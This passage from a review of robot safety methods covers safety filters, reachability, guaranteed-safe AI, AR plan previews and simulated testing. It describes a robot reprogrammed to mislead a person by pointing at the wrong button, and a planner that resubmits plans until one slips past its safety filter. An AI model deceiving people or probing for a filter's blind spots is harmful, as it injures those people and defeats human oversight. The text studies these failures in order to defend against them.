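Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, gave a similar program to a humanoid robot 60 centimetres tall. It helped a second humanoid, again standing in for a person, to choose the correct one of two buttons on the floor. About once a second, the helper simulated five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It rated the result for each robot as

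q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button in metres. The rating is close to 1 far from that button and about 0.08 on top of it. A single line of code then determined how the helper used the ratings:

- **Helpful:** maximise q for the person.
- **Competitive:** maximise q for the helper itself.
- **Aggressive:** maximise −q for the person.

In the third version, the helper robot pointed at the wrong button whenever the "person" was heading for the right one. If the "person" was already heading for the wrong one, the helper did nothing. The prediction code was the same in all three versions, so a better simulation would have made the helper better at harming people as well as helping them.

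Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots verify their ethical rules with a secure server, but they doubted this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and called for regulation. Winfield (2016) still thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. Two years later, in Robohub's *why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield had serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. However, the same attack works on any planner whose score someone can edit, so it is a stronger argument for protecting the score than for giving up prediction.

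### Safety filters and reachability

A *safety filter* checks actions proposed by a planner, a policy or a human operator and replaces those that could lead to an unsafe state, but it is difficult to know when to intervene.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and has no room to steer. A filter checks the car every tenth of a second, and the car travels 2 metres between checks. If the filter only checks whether the next state is a crash, it will not intervene until the wall is 2 metres away. Full braking would then slow the car to only 19.2 metres per second before it hits the wall.

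The filter needs to check whether the car could still avoid the wall *after* the proposed action. If it only simulated further ahead, with the car driving on at the same speed for 10 seconds, it would predict a crash whenever the wall was within 200 metres, and the car would brake much too early.

*Reachability analysis* answers this with two functions. The *margin* l(z) measures how far a state z is from failure and is negative if failure has already happened. For the car, it is the distance to the wall. The *value* V(z) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the machine does its best from now on:

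V(z) = min( l(z), maxₐ V(z′) )

Here z′ is the state that follows z after action a. If V is negative, no available action can prevent failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The filter lets an action through if V stays above zero in the next state, and otherwise switches to the action with the highest V.

The car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so the value is the car's distance from the wall minus 25. At 27.5 metres, one more step would leave 25.5 metres and a value of 0.5, so the filter allows it. At 25.5 metres, another step would leave 23.5 metres and a value of −1.5, so the filter brakes and the car stops half a metre from the wall.

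A computer can find V by working backwards from the failures. It marks every crash state, then repeatedly marks any state from which all actions lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. With 100 values each for distance and speed, the car has 10,000 states to check. An arm with six joints needs at least 12 numbers (six angles and six speeds), which gives 10²⁴ states at 100 values each, not counting the objects on the table.

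The value is also only as accurate as the model used to compute it. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the same filter would still not brake until the car was 25.5 metres from the wall, and the car would hit the wall at 14 metres per second.

### Learned filters for spills

Engineers can write down the distance to a wall, but a formula for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling would be much harder. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learned the margin and the value from camera images, using the latent states of a world model:

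1. They recorded 1,300 episodes of a Franka arm handling an open bag of Skittles. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled.
2. They trained a world model on the recordings.
3. People labelled the images that showed a spill, and a small network learned l(z) from the labels.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm practised avoiding spills inside the world model. This produced an estimate of V and a policy for the filter to use when it takes over.

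The last step uses a slightly different formula, V(z) = (1 − γ)l(z) + γ min(l(z), maxₐ V(z′)), where γ is just below 1. This change ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution. On the real robot, the filter intervened when V fell to 0.3 instead of zero, which leaves a margin for error.

The difference between l and V was clear in a simulated task where an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed attempt, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but l didn't become negative until step 28, by which time they had fallen.

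A policy that lifted the real bag from the closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, a single sweet fell out. The filter didn't hinder a better policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without it.

The filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, though it had trained only with red bags on a wooden table. But it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms. These bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model recognised them as bags but predicted their movement wrongly. They add that a filter can guard only against outcomes its world model can predict, so the training data must include some failures. Engineers can't collect examples of injuries by causing them on purpose, as they can with 150 spills of sweets.

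### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how an error in a world model can make a safety filter miss a danger. The model's training data had no examples of a car entering a certain obstacle. When the model simulated this, the car jumped to a safe place on the other side of the scene, so nothing in the simulation would trigger the filter.

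Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It uses the disagreement within an ensemble as its measure of uncertainty, u. The new margin is

min( l(z), κ(ε − u) )

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the model predicts a known failure *or* if u is above ε. Because V is calculated from this margin, the filter also avoids actions that would make an unfamiliar state unavoidable later.

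The team tested UNISafe with a real Franka arm playing Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. They replayed 50 sequences of commands that had brought the tower down. The failure rate was 8% with UNISafe and 82% with the earlier filter. This is good evidence that UNISafe blocks dangerous commands, but the replays didn't test whether the robot could still finish the game.

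In a simulated block-pulling task, UNISafe lowered one policy's failure rate from 44% to 15%, but the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 4% to 28%. The success rate still rose slightly, from 52% to 57%.

UNISafe can still miss an error that the whole ensemble shares, as Cao and Bansal showed in *When World Models Lie* (2026) with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times faster than the world model expected in a slippery area. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed low, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. It uses the recent errors to set a radius r around the next predicted state ẑ, and judges the proposed action by the worst state within that radius:

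V̄ = min V(z), for all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ r

When predictions are accurate, r is small and the filter rarely intervenes. The prediction errors and r both grew when the car reached the slippery area, and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also ran 480 tests on a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With familiar movements, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the robot jerked the tomato out, only UNISafe and the new filter still worked well. When the camera images were out of date, the best of the older filters rescued half as many attempts as the new one.

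The method can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong. If the road in the earlier example became wet 30 metres from the wall, the first unexpected reading would come too late, because the car would need 50 metres to stop. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee.

### The cost of refusing safe actions

A filter that refused every action would never miss a dangerous one, so a low miss rate means little without the rate of unnecessary refusals. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured both rates in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball past a block towards a goal.

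The team set each filter's threshold by *conformal calibration*. The filter gives every action a danger score and refuses those at or above the threshold. To keep the miss rate to at most 2%, they scored 598 known hazards and used the 11th-lowest score as the threshold, so 10 of them would have passed. If new hazards come from the same distribution, the chance that the filter misses a new one is at most 2%.

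One filter used the planner's own latent states. Another used a separate encoder that had learned only to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. The table shows the share of safe actions that each refused:

| Permitted miss rate | Planner's latent states | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
| 1% | 40% | 21% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 7% |

The planner's encoder had discarded information about the block, even though the block was visible in the camera image. The team created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The first filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs.

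A filter that uses only the latent state cannot recover information that the encoder has removed. It has to treat the two scenes alike, so it can reject the dangerous push only by rejecting the safe one too. Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped, as the resulting filter still rejected 32% of safe actions at a miss rate of about 2%.

The overall miss rate hid this weakness. The first filter missed 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3% of those caused by the block. A filter can therefore meet its guarantee on average and still miss many hazards of a particular kind, possibly the most serious kind.

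Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The first filter cut collisions to 4% of runs but also cut goals reached to 39%. The filter with the separate encoder kept goals reached at 72%, with collisions in 7% of runs. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they are a strong argument against letting a planner and its filter share an encoder.

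### One filter and many dangerous plans

A small miss rate matters more when a planner considers many plans. Suppose 100 of them are dangerous and the filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. The chance that it catches all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. To reduce that 63% to 1%, the filter could miss only about one dangerous plan in 10,000.

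A dangerous plan that gets past the filter does harm only if the planner chooses it. The planner is more likely to do so than if it chose at random, because a search for high scores tends to find the model's errors, and the filter may rely on the same model. The 2% limit in the maze applies to random pushes like those used for calibration. Mootz and colleagues have not extended it to actions chosen by a planner, which they leave for future work.

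In practice, the misses are unlikely to be independent. If all 100 plans pass an obstacle that the encoder has discarded, the filter may miss them all. Correlated misses make it less likely that *any* dangerous plan gets through, but when one does, the others probably will too, and the planner can pick the one with the best score.

If the planner responds to each refusal by submitting its next-best plan until one passes, it is in effect searching for a plan that the filter wrongly accepts. Switching to a fallback action after the first refusal avoids this, though the robot will stop more often.

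### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would replace the filter's estimate with a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which describes a system with three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- **A safety specification** states which outcomes are unacceptable, or how improbable they must be.
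- **A verifier** checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or another certificate that people can check.

For the car, the specification could be that it never touches the wall. The world model could allow for braking at between 4 and 9 metres per second squared, depending on the road. The verifier would have to prove that a controller stops the car in time for every value in that range. At 20 metres per second, a controller that starts braking 51 metres from the wall would pass, but one that waits until 26 metres would fail, even if it had never crashed in a test.

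Critics argue that nobody can model the physical world well enough to support strong safety guarantees. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson points out that a proof applies to symbols in a model, not to the world, and that nobody can measure something as complex as a human body in the detail such a guarantee would need. For example, a proof that a car's brakes work on a dry road doesn't show that they will work on ice.

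Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be exact if its predicted range is wide enough to include what will really happen. The braking range, for example, covers many road surfaces without describing any of them. The system can also check observations against the predicted range as it runs, and switch to a simple backup controller when one falls outside it.

This reply is convincing for machines with few moving parts in controlled places. It is much weaker for a household robot, because engineers can widen the range only for causes of failure they have thought of. Widening the range can also make a machine too cautious. On a dry road, the controller that allows for the worst brakes would stop the car at least 26 metres from the wall. With enough uncertainties like this, the verifier might be able to approve only doing nothing.

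The other main objection is that nobody can fully specify harm. Supporters answer that a specification can cover one machine and a short list of serious outcomes, such as crushing a person's hand, without capturing all human values. Other safeguards would handle other harms. This makes the problem more manageable, but it narrows what "guaranteed safe" means, since the proof covers only the harms on the list.

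Britain's research agency ARIA has funded this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. But the guarantees for the learned filters described above are still narrow. UNISafe's guarantee covers how often its uncertainty check raises a false alarm in familiar situations, not how often the robot causes harm. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 11,000 years of operation, and that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. If a robot met one hazard an hour, a filter that missed 2% of hazards would let one through about every 50 hours. That is about two million times the failure rate Sifakis gives, though many of the missed hazards would cause no serious harm.

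### Harms that depend on meaning and behaviour

Some harms involve no collision, spill or fall. A robot tidying a kitchen might put a bottle of drain cleaner next to a child's cup. A world model could predict the position of both objects to the millimetre and still show no sign of danger, because the danger depends on what is in the bottle and who might drink from it.

As Sifakis argues, prediction can show what might happen but cannot by itself determine what a machine *should* do. Someone has to supply that judgement, and several newer filters let people do so without retraining the system:

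- *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show the filter an image of the situation to avoid.
- *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that accepts a constraint in ordinary language, and tests eleven vision-language models as judges of whether a failure has occurred.
- *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) uses a vision-language model to name the hazard. A detector then finds its position, and the filter keeps the whole arm away from it, not just the gripper. The team also ran the system on a physical arm.

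These methods can represent harms that no engineer listed in advance, but they add a new source of error. If the vision-language model misidentifies drain cleaner as lemonade, the filter won't keep it away from the cup. Some obligations are also hard to express as a state to avoid. For example, a robot that reads someone's private letter while tidying a desk leaves the desk in the same state as one that doesn't. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* points out that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, but it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues.

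Harm can also depend on how people react. Vanderelst and Winfield's helper robot assumed that a person would always go to the button it pointed at. If people ignored the robot, or learned to do the opposite, its predictions would be wrong even if it simulated the physics perfectly.

A filter that allows for anything a person could do doesn't need to predict behaviour, but in a busy corridor it would leave the robot nowhere to go, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. Someone who can move at 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 6 metres after three seconds. A practical filter therefore has to rely on the assumption that people will behave somewhat predictably, which can be wrong. Asking a person to approve the plan first helps only if that person can spot the problem.

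### A safe fallback

A filter that blocks an action must substitute another. In the maze, the substitute was braking, and Mootz and colleagues counted a push as safe only if the ball could brake afterwards without touching anything. As long as that holds, braking remains possible at every later step. In all 2,500 braking runs the team checked, the ball came to a complete stop with no later contact.

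Few machines have such a simple fallback. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, a drone cannot switch off its motors in mid-air, and a humanoid that freezes mid-step will fall over. Each needs its own fallback, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder, landing, or finishing the step.

A learned fallback can also be wrong, so Seo and colleagues describe a version of UNISafe with a second check. If the proposed action is unsafe, the filter considers its fallback action, and if the result of that is also too uncertain, the robot halts and a person takes over. In the Jenga task, this happened when the scene looked very different from the training images, but not when only one block's colour was changed. Halting is reasonable in that task, but it would be less safe if the arm were holding a hot pan over someone's hand.

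The robot also has to be able to resume its task. In simulated tests, Cao and Bansal's filter moved the arm away from a vase before the vase toppled, but some attempts then ran out of time because the ordinary policy had never learned to continue from the new position. Running out of time is usually better than breaking a vase, but people may switch off a filter that often leaves jobs unfinished.

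For an arm carrying a full jug, a sudden stop could itself cause a spill. A better fallback would be to slow down gently and set the jug on the nearest clear surface. This fallback needs a clear surface along the route, so the filter should reject a route across the kitchen that has nowhere to put the jug down, even if the planner predicts that the arm won't spill anything.

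## What can virtual and augmented reality add?

*Extended reality* helps people who work near robots or supervise them. The term covers virtual reality, in which a headset replaces everything the wearer sees with a simulated scene, and augmented reality, which overlays simulated objects on the real scene. With a headset, people can see what a robot is about to do, correct the simulation where it is wrong, or take part in it. The planner itself doesn't need a headset. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, compares grids of numbers and would choose the same actions whether or not anyone displayed them.

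### Previewing a plan over the real scene

Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2025), in *ERUPT*, describe an open-source system that previews a robot arm's movements through a Meta Quest 3 headset. The plans come from MoveIt, a widely used program that searches for a path on which the arm hits none of the obstacles it has been told about. For an arm that has to reach around a lamp to a shelf, the process would go like this:

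1. The headset scans the room and finds flat surfaces such as the tabletop. The user puts a printed marker on the table, and the program places the base of a virtual robot there. The headset and the robot now share one set of coordinates.
2. The program sends MoveIt a list of obstacles. It can take boxes around the furniture from the room scan, and the user can add more shapes by hand, including a virtual wall around an area the arm must not enter.
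3. The user drags the virtual gripper to the shelf, and the headset calculates the joint angles that would put it there.
4. MoveIt looks for a path. If it finds one, a coloured copy of the robot moves along it over the real scene, and the user can walk around to check how close it comes to the lamp.
5. If the path looks wrong, the user moves an obstacle, changes the goal or picks another planning method, then asks again. If it looks right, the user presses a button and the real arm carries it out.
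6. The virtual robot can mirror the real one, so the user can watch for differences from the plan. The paper describes no automatic comparison.

The virtual arm appears in the right place only if the robot's position and orientation in the room are estimated accurately. If p is a point on the path in the robot's coordinates, the headset draws it at Tp, where T is that estimated position and orientation. An error of one degree in T shifts the drawn gripper by about 1.5 centimetres when it is 85 centimetres from the base, so the virtual arm could appear to clear a lamp that the real arm will hit. The error can also make the plan wrong, because the obstacles that the user places in the headset reach MoveIt through the same conversion. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction*, Tornberg, Torck and colleagues (2026) allow for this in their own system by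 adding 7 centimetres of padding around each surface.

ERUPT is fast enough for simple scenes. Adding a box to MoveIt's list took 38 milliseconds on average. Adding a detailed shape made of 20,000 triangles took 1.7 seconds, and the headset's display slowed at worst to one frame per second. More seriously, ERUPT handles only static obstacles, so a plan doesn't account for someone who walks into the arm's path. Users also can't adjust a path directly. They can only change the scene, which may not produce a better path. Ngui and colleagues have not yet tested whether the previews help people make better decisions.

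A preview can also show the right positions at the wrong speeds. In *ROS2MR*, Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues (2026) convert robot plans into files that a Quest 3 or Apple Vision Pro headset can replay at 30 frames per second. When a plan included joint speeds, the replayed joint angles were almost exact. When it had only a few widely spaced positions and no speeds, the program filled the gaps with straight lines, and the angles were typically off by only 0.85 degrees. The team warns, however, that close positions do not guarantee accurate speeds.

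Suppose a joint in a robot arm turns 40 degrees in two seconds, speeding up smoothly to 30 degrees per second and then slowing down. A preview drawn from only the start and end positions would show it turning at a steady 20 degrees per second. Someone using that preview to judge whether the arm was slow enough to work beside would underestimate its peak kinetic energy by more than half.

### Do previews help people predict a robot?

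In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether each of 14 robot arm movements would hit blocks on a table. Each person did this in three ways. In the first, a HoloLens headset drew the arm's future positions over the real table. In the second, a monitor showed the same positions in a 3D scan of the table. In the third, people had no preview and watched the real arm move, pressing a stop button if they expected a collision.

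People were right 76% of the time with the headset, 66% with the monitor and 60% with no preview. They took an average of 12 seconds per movement with the headset and 19 with the monitor, or 38% less time with the headset. (The paper reports a 62% decrease, but in fact the monitor took 62% longer.) The monitor was not significantly more accurate than having no preview, so much of the benefit seems to come from seeing the plan in its real place. The test without a preview always came first, so practice may have helped with the other two. But the order of the headset and monitor alternated, so practice doesn't explain the difference between them.

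What the display shows matters as much as the headset. In a 2018 experiment by Michael Walker and colleagues, people strung beads at six workstations for eight minutes and had to stop and move whenever a drone approached, as University of Colorado Boulder's *Augmented reality enhances robot collaboration* (2018) describes. Szafir (2019), in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality*, gives the results. All 60 participants wore a HoloLens, but one group saw no graphics. The others each saw one of four designs:

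- the drone's planned route, with arrival and departure times at each point
- an arrow showing its next movement
- graphics that changed the drone's appearance so that it seemed to look where it was going
- a small map of its current position, with a pointer when it was out of view

The first three significantly reduced the time people lost to interruptions, but the map did not. It showed the drone's current position, while people needed to know where it was headed.

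Szafir also describes a way for pilots to preview their own commands. The pilot steers a virtual copy of the drone, which cannot hit anything, and sees where the real drone would end up. University of Colorado Boulder's *Virtual Surrogate Robot* reports that this method improved on ordinary controls in several ways in a test with novice and expert pilots.

A more recent experiment by Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, had a less encouraging result. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room that stood in for a collapsed building. Half wore augmented-reality glasses, and the other half had the same information on a phone. The researchers interrupted the task three times to ask what people had noticed, what they understood and what they expected to happen next.

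The glasses helped people notice the robot. They did not help people understand or predict its behaviour, or make them more aware of their surroundings, which included a moving remote-control car and a low obstacle overhead. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people with glasses spent less time looking at a map but used that time to look at the graphics instead of the room.

The two experiments probably had different results because Rosen's participants only had to study one arm, while Qu's were walking, solving puzzles and following directions. So a preview is likely to help most when someone stops to examine it. A person glancing at a virtual arm while doing another job might miss a child entering the kitchen.

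Keeping the real scene in view also seems to help people who control a robot directly. Tornberg and colleagues had ten people use a mobile robot to carry a coffee cup and a sandwich between three tables. Each person spent ten minutes in each of four conditions:

| View | Objects grasped | Mental demand | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented reality | 3.3 | 7.7 | 67.8 |
| Mostly virtual, with outlines of real surfaces | 2.4 | 14.1 | 38.8 |
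| Virtual reality | 2.2 | 14.8 | 36.0 |
| Free to switch | 3.6 | 6.9 | 68.0 |

The team concludes that letting people switch between views improves results. The evidence for this is weak, because free switching did not significantly beat augmented reality on any measure, and people who could switch spent 83% of their time in augmented reality. There is better evidence that augmented reality was less mentally demanding than the two more virtual views. But the study tested steering a robot, so it doesn't show how well people would judge a finished plan.

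### Meeting a simulated robot before a real one

Virtual reality lets real people interact with a simulated robot, so engineers can test a planner's assumptions about people with no risk of a collision. The helper robot in Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments, for example, assumed that a person would walk to whichever button it pointed at. Engineers could put 50 people in a virtual room with a simulated version of the robot and count how many went where it pointed.

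Tornberg and colleagues cite two examples of what such tests can add. In one, a simulated robot handed people tools, and the more of a tool was hidden from view, the longer people took to grasp it. An engineer could use this to change how the real robot holds a hammer. In the other, people in virtual reality corrected a robot's picture of its surroundings by moving objects it had misplaced and adding ones it had missed. The participants found this easier than using an ordinary screen. These corrections would directly help a planner, since all its rollouts start from that picture.

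Virtual and augmented reality largely lack touch and weight. When a robot hands over a full jug, it has to let go just as the person takes the weight. A headset's controller weighs the same whether the virtual jug is full or empty, so a test can show when people reach for the handle but not whether they would drop the jug.

Graphics can make up for some of this when a person operates the robot. Many robot arms push as if a spring connected the gripper to a target point, with a force of

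F = k(x* − x)

where x* is the target, x is the gripper's position and k is the stiffness. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a target 2 centimetres below a tabletop makes the gripper press down with 10 newtons. The operator normally cannot see the target. In an experiment with 17 people, *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) found that drawing it reduced the time needed for lifting tasks by 24%, though it made no difference to sliding tasks. People could see roughly how hard the robot was pressing, but they still couldn't feel it.

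Fear is harder to account for. In 2019, Rui Li and colleagues found that people preferred to keep farther from a robot in virtual reality than from the physical robot. People also found the virtual robot more discomforting, even though it could not injure them. Engineers therefore can't assume that people will be bolder in a simulation, and they should not set a robot's working distance from virtual tests alone.

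People's reactions to what a robot shows may carry over better. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison between a physical arm on a mobile robot and a virtual arm drawn on the same kind of robot. The two worked equally well for indicating objects to people. This result is encouraging for tests of gestures and signals, but it is little evidence about handovers, where people and robots pull on the same object.

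### Showing a learned model's predictions

A headset could also show what a learned world model predicts, such as water spilling from a jug, but there is very little published evidence on this. The systems above show a planned path, a robot's current state or the expected response to a pilot's commands, and none shows a learned model's prediction of how objects will move. Measurements of existing simulators and headsets give some idea of what such a display would need.

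The picture must first keep up with the wearer's head movements. The Quest 3 can redraw its view 120 times a second, while the Interactive World Simulator produces 15 frames a second. A head turning at 100 degrees per second moves almost 7 degrees between those frames. If the headset waited for each new frame, an object a metre away would appear to slide 12 centimetres. The headset therefore has to redraw each prediction from new angles until the next one arrives.

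That is difficult with the flat images of a video world model, so a hybrid with explicit 3D structure is a better fit. The prediction can take several seconds if the robot waits for approval, but if anything moves in the meantime, the system has to discard it and start again.

Spatial errors also accumulate. If the headset's alignment has a typical error of 1 centimetre and the predicted position of a glass has an independent error of 1.5 centimetres, the combined error is √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8 centimetres. An image of the arm missing the glass by 1 centimetre is then almost no evidence that the real arm will miss it. The display could draw a band around the arm to show the possible error, and turn the band red wherever it touches an object.

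The last requirement is to show uncertainty about the outcome. If the jug spills in 3 of 20 rollouts, showing only the most likely outcome would hide the danger. The display could replay a spill next to a successful lift and give the number of spills. But a model trained on data without spills might fail to predict any.

More graphics could also make the display harder to use, given where people looked in the experiment by Qu and colleagues. Designers would need to test the display on the headset itself, because augmented-reality graphics often look noticeably different there than in a desktop simulation, as Lunding, Hubenschmid and colleagues (2025) note in their paper on *ARTHUR*, a tool for building such displays.

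### Human approval as a safeguard

Augmented reality lets a person check a robot's planned motion partly independently of the planner's model. MoveIt avoids only the obstacles on its list, and a monitor that draws the same list will leave out the same objects. Someone wearing a headset can still see the real table, and may notice the virtual arm passing through a glass that the robot did not detect.

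However, people make many mistakes even with a good preview. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plans are dangerous, and that a reviewer judges both safe and dangerous plans with the 76% accuracy that Rosen and colleagues measured. The reviewer would stop about 8 of the dangerous plans and approve 2, but would also reject about 238 safe ones, so 97% of the rejections would be false alarms. Trained operators with newer headsets should do better than novices did in 2017, but dangerous plans may also be rarer than 1 in 100, which would raise the proportion of false alarms.

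Reviewing also takes time. At 12 seconds per movement, approving each of the 18 actions in one of V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place tasks would take more than three and a half minutes. A robot that chooses new actions every second would choose about a dozen new sets before the person finished judging the first. The person could approve the whole task once, but a robot that replans while it moves may then follow a path that nobody has reviewed.

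To get around this, the user could approve limits instead of exact movements. They could draw the space in which the arm may move and set a maximum speed, and an automatic filter could enforce both however often the planner revises the plan. ERUPT's virtual obstacles already allow part of this, since MoveIt has to plan around them.

Fatigue is likely to make approval less reliable over a working day. Rosen's participants judged only 14 movements with each method, and they knew that collisions were common. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour. Someone who has just approved 300 harmless plans may stop looking closely at the next one. Asking for approval only when a plan is unusual or its outcome is irreversible would help, but the machine would have to recognise such plans.

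People can also trust a robot too much because of how it presents itself. MIT Technology Review's *Seeing the mind of a robot in augmented reality* describes a test in which a robot asked 16 volunteers clarifying questions such as "This one?" The robot finished its tasks about 25% faster, but people came to believe that it understood phrases like "to the left of" when it did not. A lifelike preview could plausibly mislead people in the same way, by making them think the robot knows everything visible in the picture.

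Wang, Phatak and colleagues studied a related mistake. People often assume that a robot sees as widely as they do. The Pepper robot in their experiment has a 54-degree field of view, about a metre wide at a distance of one metre, while people see more than 180 degrees. The team tested four kinds of augmented-reality marker with 41 people, and all four helped them judge which objects the robot could see. Blocks placed on the table at the edges of the robot's view worked best but took longer to interpret. Participants were confident with every design, and the team warns that with one of them, people who guessed wrongly might be overconfident. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a plan is safe, but a preview that marks what the robot cannot see would at least show where to be careful.

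The most important limit is that a typical preview shows the robot's intended motion but not its effects. A virtual arm can carry a virtual jug smoothly to the shelf even if the real jug is full, its handle is wet or the shelf is loose. A learned model's predictions would fill this gap, but such models tend to overpredict success. A reviewer might then see a convincing picture of the jug arriving safely, which could be worse than seeing no outcome.

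Human approval is most useful for questions that don't depend on exact distances. Software can check thousands of positions for collisions, but a person is more likely to notice that the robot is about to put drain cleaner next to a child's cup, provided the preview shows which bottle the robot will pick up and where it will put it down.

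## Can simulated tests show that a machine is safe to deploy?

A supervisor can review some of a robot's plans as they arise, but the manufacturer has to decide whether to release the robot before anyone knows what those plans will be. To inform that decision, engineers can run the finished policy through many simulated cases and count the failures:

1. They choose starting scenes and instructions that represent the robot's expected work.
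2. In each scene, the policy receives simulated camera images and issues a command. The simulator generates the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or time runs out.
3. A person or a program marks each run as a success or a failure, which gives an estimate of the policy's success rate.
4. The engineers repeat a smaller number of cases with a physical robot and check whether the results agree.

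Simulated tests are attractive mainly because they save labor. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of a robot policy called OpenVLA that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 physical trials. Physical trials are also hard to repeat exactly, because nobody can put every object back in the same place.

### Ranking policies in a physics engine

The usual reference point is SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real robots, which Li, Hsu and colleagues built in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). The team concentrated on matching how the arm moves and how the scene looks, and chose to use typical values for friction and density rather than build exact digital twins. To match the arm's movement, they set the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints using system identification. To match the scene's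 appearance, they placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

Partial matching could make the test less accurate. For three policies that opened and closed drawers, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 27 percentage points when the team matched nothing and 14 points when it matched everything. The difference was 33 points when the team matched the drawer and the arm but left out the photographed background.

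The team compared six policies on three tasks, with 54 to 75 physical trials per policy for each task. It used the *Pearson correlation*, r, to measure agreement between simulated and real success. If each policy is a point on a graph of simulated against real success, r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and about 0 when there is no linear relationship. Across the three tasks, r averaged 0.924. Another test, which is easier to run, measures how well a policy predicts the actions in recordings it hasn't seen. Its results had an average correlation of only 0.308 with real success.

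Li, Hsu and colleagues also introduced a measure of wrong rankings, the *mean maximum rank violation*:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wᵢⱼ

N is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulation puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed 50%, 52% and 80% of the time in reality. If the simulation swaps the first two, the MMRV is only 0.013, because choosing the worse of the two would lower the success rate by only two percentage points. If it swaps the first and the last, the MMRV is 0.293. SIMPLER's average was 0.056.

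SIMPLER also predicted a weakness that nobody had tested on the physical robot, which was sensitivity to the arm's appearance. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded at one simulated task when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. When the team covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's. This is good evidence that a simulation can reveal why a policy fails as well as how often. But the team describes SIMPLER as a guide for improving policies and does not propose it as a replacement for physical tests.

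### Video models as test environments

With a video world model, researchers don't have to build each scene by hand. For *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 14-billion-parameter video generator using 1,400 robot recordings, then tested four policies in it. On three tasks that the team also built in RoboTwin, a physics engine, the average correlation with real success was 0.942 for the video model and 0.411 for RoboTwin. The team used RoboTwin because SIMPLER did not support its robot, so the result does not show that video models are better than the best hand-built tests.

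The exact correlations also mean little with so few policies. Two unrelated, normally distributed sets of four scores still have a 5% chance of a correlation of 0.9 or more. Three high correlations in a row are unlikely to be luck, but 0.94 is not reliably better than 0.85.

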